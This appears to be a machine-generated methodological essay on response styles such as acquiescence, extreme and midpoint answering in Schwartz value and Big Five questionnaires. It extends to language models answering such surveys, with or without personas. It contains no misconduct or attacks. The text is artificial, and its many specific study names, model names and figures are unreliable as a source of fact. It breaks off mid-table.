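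The Stress figures don't settle the question either. When the map could take any shape, the raw data had lower Stress every time, though only by .001 in the ESS. Borg and Bardi had expected centered data to fit better even then. Centered data did fit a perfect circle better, but they would do so whether centering had removed a habit or a real difference in how much people care, since both raise all ten scores together.

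They also used unfolding, which places people and values in the same space, with each person close to the values they rate highly. With raw ratings, this took three dimensions. The values formed the usual circle on an almost flat disc, and people with lower mean ratings lay further from the disc. The correlation between distance and mean rating ranged from −.76 to −.87. The mean rating is thus largely separate from the pattern of priorities, so a researcher can study both. But the method converts low ratings into large distances, so a person would lie far from the disc whether they were indifferent to the values or had a habit of giving low ratings.

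### Value-guidedness or a habit of agreeing

Borg and Bardi propose that a person's mean rating partly measures "value-guidedness", or how much values guide that person at all. Someone who rates every value low may not care much about any of them. People who consider at least some values very important should have a stronger sense of meaning, and so report higher well-being.

They tested this on the ESS sample with five questions about well-being and three about religion and social life, for which they expected general value-guidedness to matter less. The table shows how answers to these questions correlate with the mean rating and with two of the ten values.

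| Measure | Mean rating | Self-direction: raw / centered | Tradition: raw / centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of direction in life | .22 | .23 / .11 | .06 / −.07 |
| Optimistic about the future | .21 | .22 / .10 | .02 / −.11 |
| Positive about oneself | .24 | .23 / .09 | .04 / −.12 |
| Energy in the past week | .17 | .18 / .09 | −.01 / −.13 |
| Health | .14 | .18 / .11 | −.10 / −.22 |
| Meeting friends, relatives or colleagues | .09 | .11 / .07 | −.07 / −.14 |
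| Religiousness | .11 | −.03 / −.13 | .33 / .30 |
| Attending religious services | .07 | −.06 / −.13 | .27 / .26 |

The results fit the proposal. The mean rating correlates more strongly with each of the five well-being questions than with any of the other three. Raw self-direction predicts a sense of direction in life better than centered self-direction does, but the mean rating alone predicts it almost as well as the raw score (.22 against .23), so much of the raw score's advantage seems to come from the mean rating it contains. The effects are also small. A correlation of .23 accounts for about 5 percent of the variance, and one of .11 for about 1 percent.

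A response habit could also explain the correlation. A person who leans toward the favourable end of any scale will rate values as important and will also agree that they feel positive about themselves. The two answers would then correlate even if values had nothing to do with well-being. None of the eight questions is reverse-worded, so a habit of agreeing and really being guided by values would both produce positive correlations throughout.

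The size of the correlations is a weak clue. Two of the three largest are with the statements about optimism and feeling positive, which people answered on a scale from disagree to agree. The correlations with energy and health, which used other response scales, are smaller. A habit of agreeing would produce roughly this pattern. But the correlation with a sense of direction is as strong as those with optimism and feeling positive, and that question's scale ran from "not at all" to "completely". This is also the correlation that value-guidedness predicts best.

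A third possibility is that well-being influences the ratings. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* suggests that depressed people are less inclined to find values important. The mean rating would then carry real information, but more about people's mood than about how much values guide them.

A reverse-worded statement, such as "I often feel that my life has no direction", would help to separate these explanations. If a high mean rating reflects being guided by one's values, people with high means should tend to disagree with the statement, so its correlation with the mean rating should be negative. If a high mean rating reflects a habit of agreeing, the correlation should be positive.

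### How much a shared habit could contribute

Lilleoja and Saris (2015), in *Does Correction for Measurement Error Have an Effect on the Structure*, provide a way to estimate the size of the habit. They analysed PVQ-40 answers from 1,240 people in Estonia. In their model, two items correlate partly because of the values they measure and partly because people answer both in the same format. The second part is:

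correlation added by the shared method = r₁ × m₁ × m₂ × r₂

Here r is an item's reliability coefficient and m is the effect of the method on it. Lilleoja and Saris took both from a program that predicts the quality of survey questions from experiments with more than 3,700 questions. For the Estonian speakers, r averaged .80 and m averaged .37, so the shared method adds about .09 to the correlation between any two items. Two value items with an observed correlation of zero would have a true correlation of about −.16 after correction for the method and for unreliability.

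These figures allow a rough estimate for the ESS. Most PVQ-21 scores average two items, which cancels some random error, so the shared part makes up more of the score. With the instrument's average alpha of .57, method effects would add about .13 to the correlation, roughly half of the observed .27. The estimate applies predictions for the PVQ-40 in Estonia to a different questionnaire in 29 countries, and it would miss a habit that people carry into every format. Still, it suggests that method effects are too large to ignore but may not explain the whole correlation.

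Country-level data also suggest a habit. He and colleagues measured acquiescence with questions from eight international surveys on other subjects, such as social issues and motivation at school, and compared it with SVS scores. Countries where people agreed more with those questions also had higher raw scores on all seven of Schwartz's country-level values. The correlations were .64 for egalitarianism and .51 for hierarchy, which are supposed to be opposites. Correcting for each country's mean rating reduced them to .04 and .32. On average, acquiescence accounted for 18.9 percent of the variance in raw scores and 10.5 percent in corrected ones.

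The correction removed less than half of the association. For socially desirable responding, the share of variance rose slightly, from 10.0 to 13.9 percent. The link with acquiescence may also partly reflect real cultural differences. People agree more in less affluent countries, where they also tend to put more weight on fitting in, and He and colleagues suggest that agreeing may be part of how people in a culture communicate.

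They also cite a study that compared ratings with behaviour. When asked how much they liked products and intended to buy them, people in southern European countries gave higher ratings than people in western European ones. Their actual purchases showed no corresponding differences, so the higher ratings in that case came from a style of answering.

### Response styles as part of personality

Jia He and Fons van de Vijver question whether researchers should remove response styles at all. In *A general response style factor* (2013), they measured acquiescence, extreme responding, midpoint responding and socially desirable responding in 548 Dutch nationals and 1,116 immigrants in the Netherlands, and found that a general factor underlay all four. They interpret this factor as a "communication filter" that moderates what people report about themselves.

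He and Van de Vijver (2015), in *Self-presentation styles in self-reports*, surveyed a nationally representative Dutch sample three times over five years. They extracted one general factor each from response styles, personality ratings and value ratings. All three were related to a single underlying factor, which they call self-presentation. This factor had small, stable effects on the relations among other psychological variables, and they recommend against correcting scores for response styles.

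Researchers have since cited this recommendation as a reason not to center value scores, but it only partly applies. The general response style factor in the 2015 study consisted of extreme, midpoint and socially desirable responding, and did not include acquiescence, the style that centering is best suited to remove. Using rating scales to show that response styles reflect personality is also circular, because the same habits affect the personality ratings.

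*Response styles and personality traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, relates response styles to a forced-choice personality questionnaire, in which respondents choose between statements. Respondents can't agree with every statement, so any link between style and personality is harder to attribute to the same response habit affecting both measures.

Past use of score corrections doesn't easily settle the question. Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, reviewed studies published in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* between 1970 and 2002 and found that corrections had become more common in the 1990s. Borg and Bardi report that he called the results "ambiguous". Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, identify the underlying difficulty, which is that there is no objective indicator of a person's true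 level on a psychological trait to check a corrected score against.

The choice of correction can also matter. *An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures* (2020) compared several corrections on data from students. Average scores and the relations between variables changed with the procedure, although the psychological meaning of the constructs did not. But *On being better than average in values* found highly consistent results with raw and centered scores.

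### Best-worst scaling

Another approach is to stop asking for ratings. In best-worst scaling, respondents see several small sets of values and pick the most and the least important one in each. The usual score for a value is a simple count:

best-worst score = times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important

Suppose a respondent ranks benevolence first, then security, achievement and power. Four sets of three cover every possible combination:

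| Set | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, security, achievement | Benevolence | Achievement |
| Benevolence, security, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Benevolence, achievement, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Security, achievement, power | Security | Power |

Benevolence scores 3 − 0 = +3, security 1 − 0 = +1, achievement 0 − 1 = −1 and power 0 − 3 = −3. Each value appears three times, so nobody can raise all the scores at once by being agreeable, and there are no scale endpoints to overuse.

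Other habits can still affect the result. A respondent who always picks the first value in a set as most important and the last as least important would get the same four scores in this example without reading any of the values, so researchers need to vary the order. The counts also lose some information about how strong a preference is. Someone who cares far more about benevolence than about anything else gets the same +3 as someone who barely prefers it, as long as both choose consistently.

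Lee, Soutar and Louviere (2008) developed a version of this format as an alternative to the SVS in *The Best-Worst Scaling Approach*. Lee, Sneddon, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) extended it to the refined theory in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best-Worst Scaling Approach*. Both studies broadly recovered the circular structure. This is good evidence that the circle is not a by-product of how people use rating scales, since these respondents did not use one.

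Best-worst scores can't show whether Borg and Bardi are right about value-guidedness. Like centered scores, they sum to zero for every respondent, so they carry no information about how much a person cares about values overall. If the mean rating does help to predict well-being, best-worst scores should miss that contribution even if every respondent answers honestly.

### Applying the human evidence to models

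The evidence from people is a good reason to look at a model's relative scores. People's value priorities form the same circle across samples and formats, and they relate to religiosity as Schwartz's theory predicts. Researchers would need to test separately whether a model's priorities predict what it does, because Schwartz describes trade-offs that people face in their own lives.

The case for treating the mean rating as meaningful is harder to apply to language models, because it rests on correlations with well-being across thousands of people. A model has no health or social contact to report, and its rating of its own optimism could reflect the same response habits as its other answers. Repeated runs of one model are also no substitute for a sample of thousands of people.

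Pooling ratings from different models can also distort the correlations between values. Fischer and Milfont give an example with two groups of people. Within each group, those who cry more laugh less, but if one group gives higher ratings to every question, the correlation in the combined data can vanish or even turn positive. Likewise, if some developers' models rate everything higher than others do, two values that conflict within each family of models might seem to go together in the pooled data.

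So if a model's mean rating goes up after steering, the surveys of people don't establish whether the rise is a response style or a stronger commitment to values. The comparison of product ratings with actual purchases suggests a better test. A researcher can check whether the model with the higher ratings also acts on those values more often when doing so has a drawback, for example when being honest means failing a task.

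## Tests of models without a persona: agreement, direction and extreme answers

Meyer and colleagues compared 56 language models with 20,993 people, using the reverse-keyed items of a personality inventory to separate response habits from traits. They found that the models' scores differed mostly because some models tend to answer high and others low, regardless of the item's content. They did not test value questionnaires, but the same habit would raise or lower value ratings too.

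### Separating the trait from the bias

The equations given earlier for ordinary and reverse-keyed items are two cases of a single formula. Meyer and colleagues write the rating that respondent i gives to item j as:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

As before, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's true level and b the bias. The random error is e, and the key k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

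Let F be the respondent's average rating on the ordinary items and R the average on the reverse-keyed items, before any recoding. Then:

estimated trait = m + (F − R) / 2

estimated bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

The table applies these formulas to five invented respondents who rate two items on a scale from 1 to 5, so m = 3.

| Respondent | "I am extraverted" | "I am introverted" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
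|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by content | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agrees with both | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Disagrees with both | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Extraverted and prone to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Uses only the endpoints | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The last row shows that the method counts extreme responding as part of the trait. Someone whose true level is 4 but who always picks an endpoint gets a bias of zero and a trait estimate of 5. Midpoint responding also distorts the trait estimate, pulling it toward 3. Meyer and colleagues left both response styles out to keep the model simple, and note that estimating them would place further demands on the questionnaire's design.

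### What 56 models did

The main test used the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits. Between 40 and 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The test covered 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models from spring 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Each model received each item in its own fresh context, at temperature zero.

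Meyer and colleagues then correlated F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R go up together. Writing σθ² and σb² for the variances of trait and bias, and leaving out random error:

correlation of F and R = (σb² − σθ²) / (σb² + σθ²)

share of variance due to bias = σb² / (σb² + σθ²) = (1 + correlation) / 2

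A correlation of −1 means that all the variance comes from the trait, and +1 that it all comes from bias.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| Without five one-answer models | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

By this formula, bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, depending on the trait, and for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The second row leaves out the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. Four of these have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and one has 30 billion. Without them, bias still accounts for roughly 78 to 87 percent of the variation between models.

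The 81 to 90 percent is bias's share of the differences between models, not of any one model's answer. If developers trained all their models toward similar personalities, σθ² would be small, and even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining differences. The models' trait estimates do cluster near the midpoint of the scale. Avoiding the endpoints would have a similar effect, because it shrinks the differences in estimated trait.

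The size of the bias, averaged over the instruments that had enough items of both kinds, ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across models, with a mean of 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The average human profile scored 0.09, which is a demanding comparison because individual people's biases partly cancel in an average. On the personality inventory, proprietary models had about the same bias as the median individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion.

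Proprietary models are thus less biased but not free of bias. Among the open-weight models, larger ones tended to be only slightly less biased. The correlation between absolute bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, and was not significant for any trait. Models released since then may be less biased.

### A bias in both directions

The bias was towards agreement in some models, which rated both kinds of item too high, and towards disagreement in others, which rated both too low. A model in the second group tends to give low ratings both to statements that it worries and to statements that it stays calm.

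This counts against two obvious explanations. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, should push models toward agreement. Socially desirable responding should not appear as bias in this analysis, because a model whose answers make it look calm will deny worrying and affirm keeping its cool, and the formulas score both answers as low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

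They also found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one inventory but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. We therefore can't measure a model's bias once on a personality inventory and subtract it from the model's ratings on every other instrument.

An earlier study had found agreement only. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared them with about a million people who had taken it online. They recoded the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from that of the ordinary items:

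agree bias = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6

On a five-point scale, this is exactly twice the bias in the 2026 formula. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5. The models' scores equal biases of 0.3 and 0.75 in the 2026 formula. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 percent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. All three models leaned the same way, so there was no sign that others might lean the opposite way.

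### Yes, no and disagreement

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested for agreement bias with yes/no questions instead of ratings. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o on nine tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a clause. Three other versions asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, and whether the model disagrees. A fifth version asked "don't you agree", which is ambiguous even for people.

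The study concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, but its counts suggest a different description. The table shows how many of the 3,394 English answers per model and version accept the first option (for example, that the clause is valid).

| Model | Two options: picks the first | "Is it …?" Yes | "Do you agree …?" Yes | "Do you disagree …?" No |
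|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,476 |

If the models tended to write "no", the last column should be higher than the first, because "no" accepts the option there. It is lower for all five models. The study reports an increase for four of them because it compares these "no" answers with neutral answers that mean the opposite. For GPT-4o, it compares 1,476 "no" answers with the 1,265 times the model picked the second option. When answers are matched by meaning, the models reject the statement more often in every version, by answering "no" when asked if it is true and "yes" when asked if they disagree.

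On either reading, the English results do not show acquiescence, which would have raised the second and third columns. In German, the plain yes/no version lowered acceptance for three models and raised it for two, and there was no clear pattern in Polish either. The study also cites earlier work with 176 questions and older models, which found that the wording affected answers, but not in a consistent direction.

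These questions are very different from value portraits. They concern contracts and definitions, many have a correct answer, and they don't ask the model about itself. But like Meyer and colleagues' results, the results on these questions don't support assuming that a model leans toward agreement without measuring it first.

### Option order and labels

A model's apparent tendency to choose high or low ratings may come partly from how the options are presented. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 a 300-item personality inventory with the options in their usual order and then reversed. With some prompts, the trait scores changed considerably. The paper cites studies of people in which reversing the order made no difference.

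Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, kept the answer options in the same order and changed their symbols, using 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5. They also varied the task instruction and the wording of the item and of a persona description. Each of these four elements had five versions, which gave 625 combinations per item and persona. They tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On a five-point Big Five questionnaire, two prompts with the same meaning produced answer distributions that were 0.5 to 1.05 scale points apart on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the symbols or the instruction shifted the answers more than rewording the item did.

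Stability under such changes isn't always a good sign. Llama-3.2-1B's answers hardly shifted under some of them, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process the changed part of the prompt. Meyer and colleagues list the same model among the five that gave the same answer to every item.

Position also affects choices between two texts. *STONIC* had models choose between their own earlier answer and a prewritten one, in both orders. Order significantly affected the choices in all 18 model configurations that met the paper's criteria for data quality. Ten leaned toward option A, by up to 16 percentage points, and eight leaned away from it, by up to 11. The median shift was about 2 points, so an average over models would have hidden most of the effect.

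### High reliability from a shared bias

A bias that affects every item in a questionnaire makes the answers rise and fall together across respondents, just as a shared trait does. Either can therefore produce a high Cronbach's alpha, which questionnaire studies often report as evidence that the items measure one thing.

Meyer and colleagues' model shows how much difference the keying makes. Before computing alpha, researchers recode the reverse-keyed items, which turns a bias of +b on those items into −b. In a long questionnaire where a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between two items is then approximately:

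σθ² + (1 − 2p)² σb²

With no reverse-keyed items, bias contributes as much as the trait would if it varied equally. With a quarter of the items reversed, its contribution falls to a quarter, and with half reversed it disappears. (In a short balanced questionnaire it is slightly negative, which is how alpha can drop below zero.)

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, made up of the five personality scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. An instrument's share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between its items in the models' answers, and at −.41 in people's. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96, which would normally count as very good. On balanced instruments, the correlation between items fell to about zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −.52.

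Response bias can also affect the behavioural tasks, which observe choices instead of asking for ratings. In a choice between lotteries, a model that prefers the label "B" looks like a risk-taker whenever B is the risky option. The task has to put the risky option under each label in different trials to distinguish a preference for the label from a preference for risk.

The result held in all ten conditions that Meyer and colleagues tried, which varied whether the model saw earlier items, how they extracted the answer and which way the scale ran. The correlations ranged from −.83 to −.95. Leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation barely changed the correlations between F and R, so trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the result.

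### What model questionnaires have in common

Factors other than directional bias can also link a model's answers across unrelated questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, with a neutral prompt. They computed a score for each questionnaire and looked for dimensions that the scores share. The first dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance between models and the second for 12.0 percent. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation above .5 with the first dimension.

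Some items correlate positively with this dimension and others negatively, whereas nearly all should correlate in the same direction if it were only a habit of agreeing. Three annotators who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, tended to correlate positively with the dimension, and items that make a good impression tended to correlate negatively. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the dimension partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself, and partly socially desirable responding. The six properties together explain only 22.1 percent of the variation in the items' correlations.

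A model's willingness to claim experiences could well affect its ratings of value portraits too. A model that denies having personal goals, as DeepSeek did in Segerer's study, may rate many portraits low, which would lower its mean rating.

The 45 questionnaires included a 30-item version of the Schwartz Value Survey, which 35 of the models completed. The analysis found three factors in their answers, and the first accounted for 20.2 percent of the variance. That percentage doesn't measure the size of a uniform shift, because the method rotates the factors to make them easier to interpret, which spreads any shared variance among them.

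### What carries over to value questionnaires

On a value portrait, k is always +1, so the model of Meyer and colleagues reduces to the equation used earlier to explain centering, with b in place of the constant shift s. Nobody can calculate b from the portraits alone, but centering removes it if it is the same for all of them. The personality results are therefore a strong reason to distrust comparisons of raw value scores between models. They are a much weaker reason to distrust comparisons of centered scores, unless b differs between values or ratings reach the end of the scale.

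Similar caution applies to reliability figures. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times each. The prompt asked how well each portrait matched the personality that the model's creators had intended. They reported good reliability and found that all four models put more weight on universalism and self-direction than people do, and less on achievement, power and security. The reliability is weak evidence that the items measure values, because alpha also rises if a model gives somewhat higher answers to all items in some runs than in others. The findings about priorities are better supported because Hadar-Shoval and colleagues centered the scores.

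### Flat and extreme answers on the Schwartz questionnaires

Models don't generally give every item on a value questionnaire the same rating. Song and colleagues measured the share of the variance among a model's 40 ratings on the PVQ-40 that is explained by which of the ten values an item measures. If the items were assigned to values at random, the expected share would be (10 − 1)/(40 − 1), or .231. The share averaged .526 across the eight open-weight models and was highest for Qwen2.5-72B, at .715. Only GPT-OSS-20B, at .200, was not above the share expected by chance.

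This fits with the personality results, because Song and colleagues compare items within one model, while Meyer and colleagues compare models with each other. A model can consistently rate benevolence above power and still give higher ratings than another model for reasons unrelated to values. Song and colleagues' measure stays the same if every rating rises by a point or if all the ratings are stretched around their mean. It can therefore show that a model distinguishes between values, but it can't detect acquiescence or uniform exaggeration.

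This evidence of attention to content depends on how the items are worded. Song and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. Training raised the average share from .417 to .613, but not when items were reworded to make the value less obvious (.453 before and .447 after). The training seems to have made the models react more strongly to recognisable value words, which does not necessarily mean that their priorities became more consistent.

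Rozen and colleagues found that, with the basic prompt, models answering the PVQ-RR tended either to repeat nearly the same answers in every run or to answer inconsistently on items for the same value. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature zero, some values had no variance between runs, so the correlations among values could not be calculated. Repeating the same answers across runs is different from giving every portrait the same rating, because the repeated answers may still show a clear order of priorities.

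Extreme responding is harder to assess, because value scores, rank correlations and alpha don't show how often a model chose a 1 or a 6. Models that imitate survey respondents seem to use the endpoints less than people do. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), 27 percent of people's answers were endpoints, compared with 2.4 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's. That may not hold for a model answering without a persona. Any study could show how often its model gave extreme answers by publishing the count of each response option.

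### Flipping the scale instead of the statement

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of the existing items, which is easier than writing reverse-keyed ones. They have not tested this. They did try reversing the scale on every item, but that doesn't help because the bias still affects all items in the same direction.

The next table shows what half-flipping could detect on a PVQ scale. A hypothetical model rates two portraits of the same value, and its true answer to both is 4, "moderately like me". The first portrait uses the usual scale. The second uses a reversed scale, where 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", so the researcher subtracts that rating from 7 afterwards.

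| Habit | First rating | Second rating | Second, recoded | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One step toward higher numbers | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| One step toward "like me" | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Flipping detects the bias of the model that favors high numbers and of the one that always answers 5, and averaging over both directions recovers the true answer for the first. Neither method works for the model that leans toward the words "like me", because half the difference between its two answers is zero, as it would be for a model with no bias.

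The PVQ-RR has three items for each of its 19 values, so half-flipping leaves some values with two ordinary items and one flipped, and others with the reverse. A pull of 0.6 points toward high numbers would raise the first group's scores by 0.2 and lower the second group's by 0.2. The resulting gap of 0.4 would remain after centering and could be mistaken for a difference in priorities.

Song and colleagues avoid this by asking every item in both directions, which doubles the number of questions. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) does the same with simulated respondents, reversing the order of unnumbered options. Both studies average the two answers. The difference between the answers is also worth reporting, because it measures how strongly the layout of the scale affects each model.

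## Simulated respondents: how personas change the use of the scale

Researchers often ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a left-wing voter or a 46-year-old manager. The ratings can then change for three reasons. Playing a role may alter how the model uses the scale, whatever the role is. The model may reproduce a real difference between the people described and the average person. Or it may caricature them by exaggerating whatever the description mentions.

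Suppose older people rate tradition 0.4 points higher than the population does, and stimulation 0.4 points lower. When answering as an older person, an accurate model would shift its ratings of those two values by the same amounts, while one that caricatures older people might shift each by 1.5 points. Role-playing might also raise the model's ratings of all ten values by half a point. Centering removes this uniform increase but not the exaggeration, which can be detected only by comparing the model's answers with those of real older people.

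### Simulated employees avoid the ends of the scale

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a questionnaire as 100 real employees. The 100 came from a sample of 263 Lithuanian employees who had rated 68 items about change at work, their engagement and their performance, none of which measures Schwartz's values. Each employee's profile gave eleven facts, such as age, job role, education and how relevant recent changes at work had been to that person. The prompt included instructions to use the full range of the scale and not to adjust answers to make a good impression.

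The table shows the average for all models and the results for eight of them. The last column gives agreement relative to people, in standard deviations of the human sample.

| | Endpoint answers | Midpoint answers | Standard deviation of one respondent's ratings | Agreement relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27% | 21% | 1.19 | 0 |
| Average of 37 models | 5% | 38% | 0.79 | +0.24 |
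| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 15% | 30% | 0.94 | +0.42 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 13% | 26% | 0.88 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 27% | 1.03 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3% | 38% | 0.80 | +0.69 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1% | 50% | 0.69 | +1.26 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 44% | 0.75 | −0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 48% | 0.66 | −0.36 |

None of the 37 models overused the endpoints. All of them chose endpoints less often than the employees did and the midpoint more often.

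The models' ratings lost variance both within a single questionnaire and between respondents. Within a questionnaire, the standard deviation fell from 1.19 to 0.79, leaving about 44 percent of the variance. The loss between respondents was larger. On a typical work performance item, the median model's standard deviation across respondents was 0.55 times the human one, leaving about 30 percent of the variance. On work engagement items, it was 0.47 times the human one, leaving about 22 percent.

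If the same compression occurred on a value questionnaire, centered scores would be about a third too small, and a simulated person would seem to have weaker priorities than the real one. Dividing the centered scores by the respondent's standard deviation would correct this. But the PVQ has no midpoint to choose, so the effect there could well be different.

Instructions about the scale can change some of this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six of the models to use the whole scale, including the extremes, and to answer with the natural variability of a real person. The share of endpoint answers rose from 4 to 10 percent, and the standard deviation rose from 0.82 to 0.99. Agreement also rose slightly, from +0.21 to +0.33, although they were also told not to be too agreeable. Showing the models three real employees' complete answers had almost no effect. A persona prompt that includes advice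 on how to answer can therefore change the ratings in ways unrelated to the persona.

Newer models may compress the scale more. *Probable but Not Valid*, the October 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, added 11 models released after the first audit. For these models, the median spread across respondents was 0.46 of the human value, compared with 0.56 for the older models. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so I would treat it as a possibility to check.

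### Agreement and misread items

Thirteen of the 68 items are reverse-keyed, so both studies could measure agreement separately from content. Their agreement index is Meyer and colleagues' estimate of directional bias, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the first audit, 29 of the 37 models agreed more than the employees did, mostly by a small amount. All six Claude models scored below the employees, while all five OpenAI models scored above them. If the models show the same tendencies on value portraits, raw scores would make OpenAI's models look more committed to every value than Anthropic's.

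The first version of the audit measured acquiescence wrongly, as the average rating on ordinary items minus the average on reverse-keyed ones. That difference is large for people who follow the content of the items and zero for someone who agrees with everything. The audit also compared recoded human answers with unrecoded model answers. Together, these errors made GPT-5.4-mini appear 1.29 standard deviations more acquiescent than people. With the balanced index and answers coded the same way, the difference is 0.21 standard deviations.

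The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models". These language models don't write an answer but give the probability of each option on the scale. The researchers averaged the scale points, weighted by these probabilities, and rounded the result. The next table shows agreement by type of item, again in human standard deviations.

| | Agreement index | Ordinary items | Reverse-keyed items | Endpoint answers | Spread across respondents (people = 1) |
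|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 47 text-generating models | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 | 3% | 0.54 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 | 20% | 0.35 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 | 6% | 0.48 |
| Jev 1.13 | +1.01 | +1.10 | +0.92 | 8% | 0.46 |
| Mercury Decide | +0.78 | +0.88 | +0.68 | 13% | 0.59 |
| Clef Omni | −0.27 | −0.96 | +0.41 | 2% | 0.44 |

Solar Decide Flash has a strong tendency to agree, rating both ordinary and negatively worded items far above the human level. Microsoft-Decision-1 instead tends to rate negatively worded items as if they were positively worded, while its ratings of ordinary items are slightly low. Its average rating for "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. The index alone would make both models look very prone to agreeing.

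The typical text-generating model rates ordinary items lower than people do and reverse-keyed items higher, which is the pattern that compression toward the middle of the scale produces. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, a person might average 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones, while a compressed version of the same answers might average 3.6 and 2.4. Both pairs average 3, so agreement hasn't changed. On a questionnaire with only ordinary items, however, the mean rating would fall from 4 to 3.6. Value questionnaires have only ordinary items, so a simulated respondent could have a low mean rating without any tendency to disagree.

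Decision models underuse the ends of the scale partly because each recorded answer is a rounded average. For the item "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", Jev 1.13 gave the five options probabilities of .01, .15, .53, .30 and .01. The average is 3.15, so the recorded answer is 3. An average must reach 4.5 to round to 5, which requires most of the probability to be on the top option. Drawing answers at random from the probabilities brought the distribution of answers much closer to the human one for every decision model. It also weakened the correlations between items, because the researchers drew each answer separately.

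The interface may also affect agreement scores. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as a text generator and as a decision model. It scored +0.53 on agreement as a generator and +1.48 as a decision model. The prompts also differed, and the researchers could not confirm that both versions use the same weights.

### Real differences and caricature

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one profile field at a time and reran the questionnaire to measure each field's effect. The table shows the average change across 12 scores, in human standard deviations, next to the difference between the corresponding groups of real employees.

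| Changed field | Change in the models' scores | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | 0.11, not significant |

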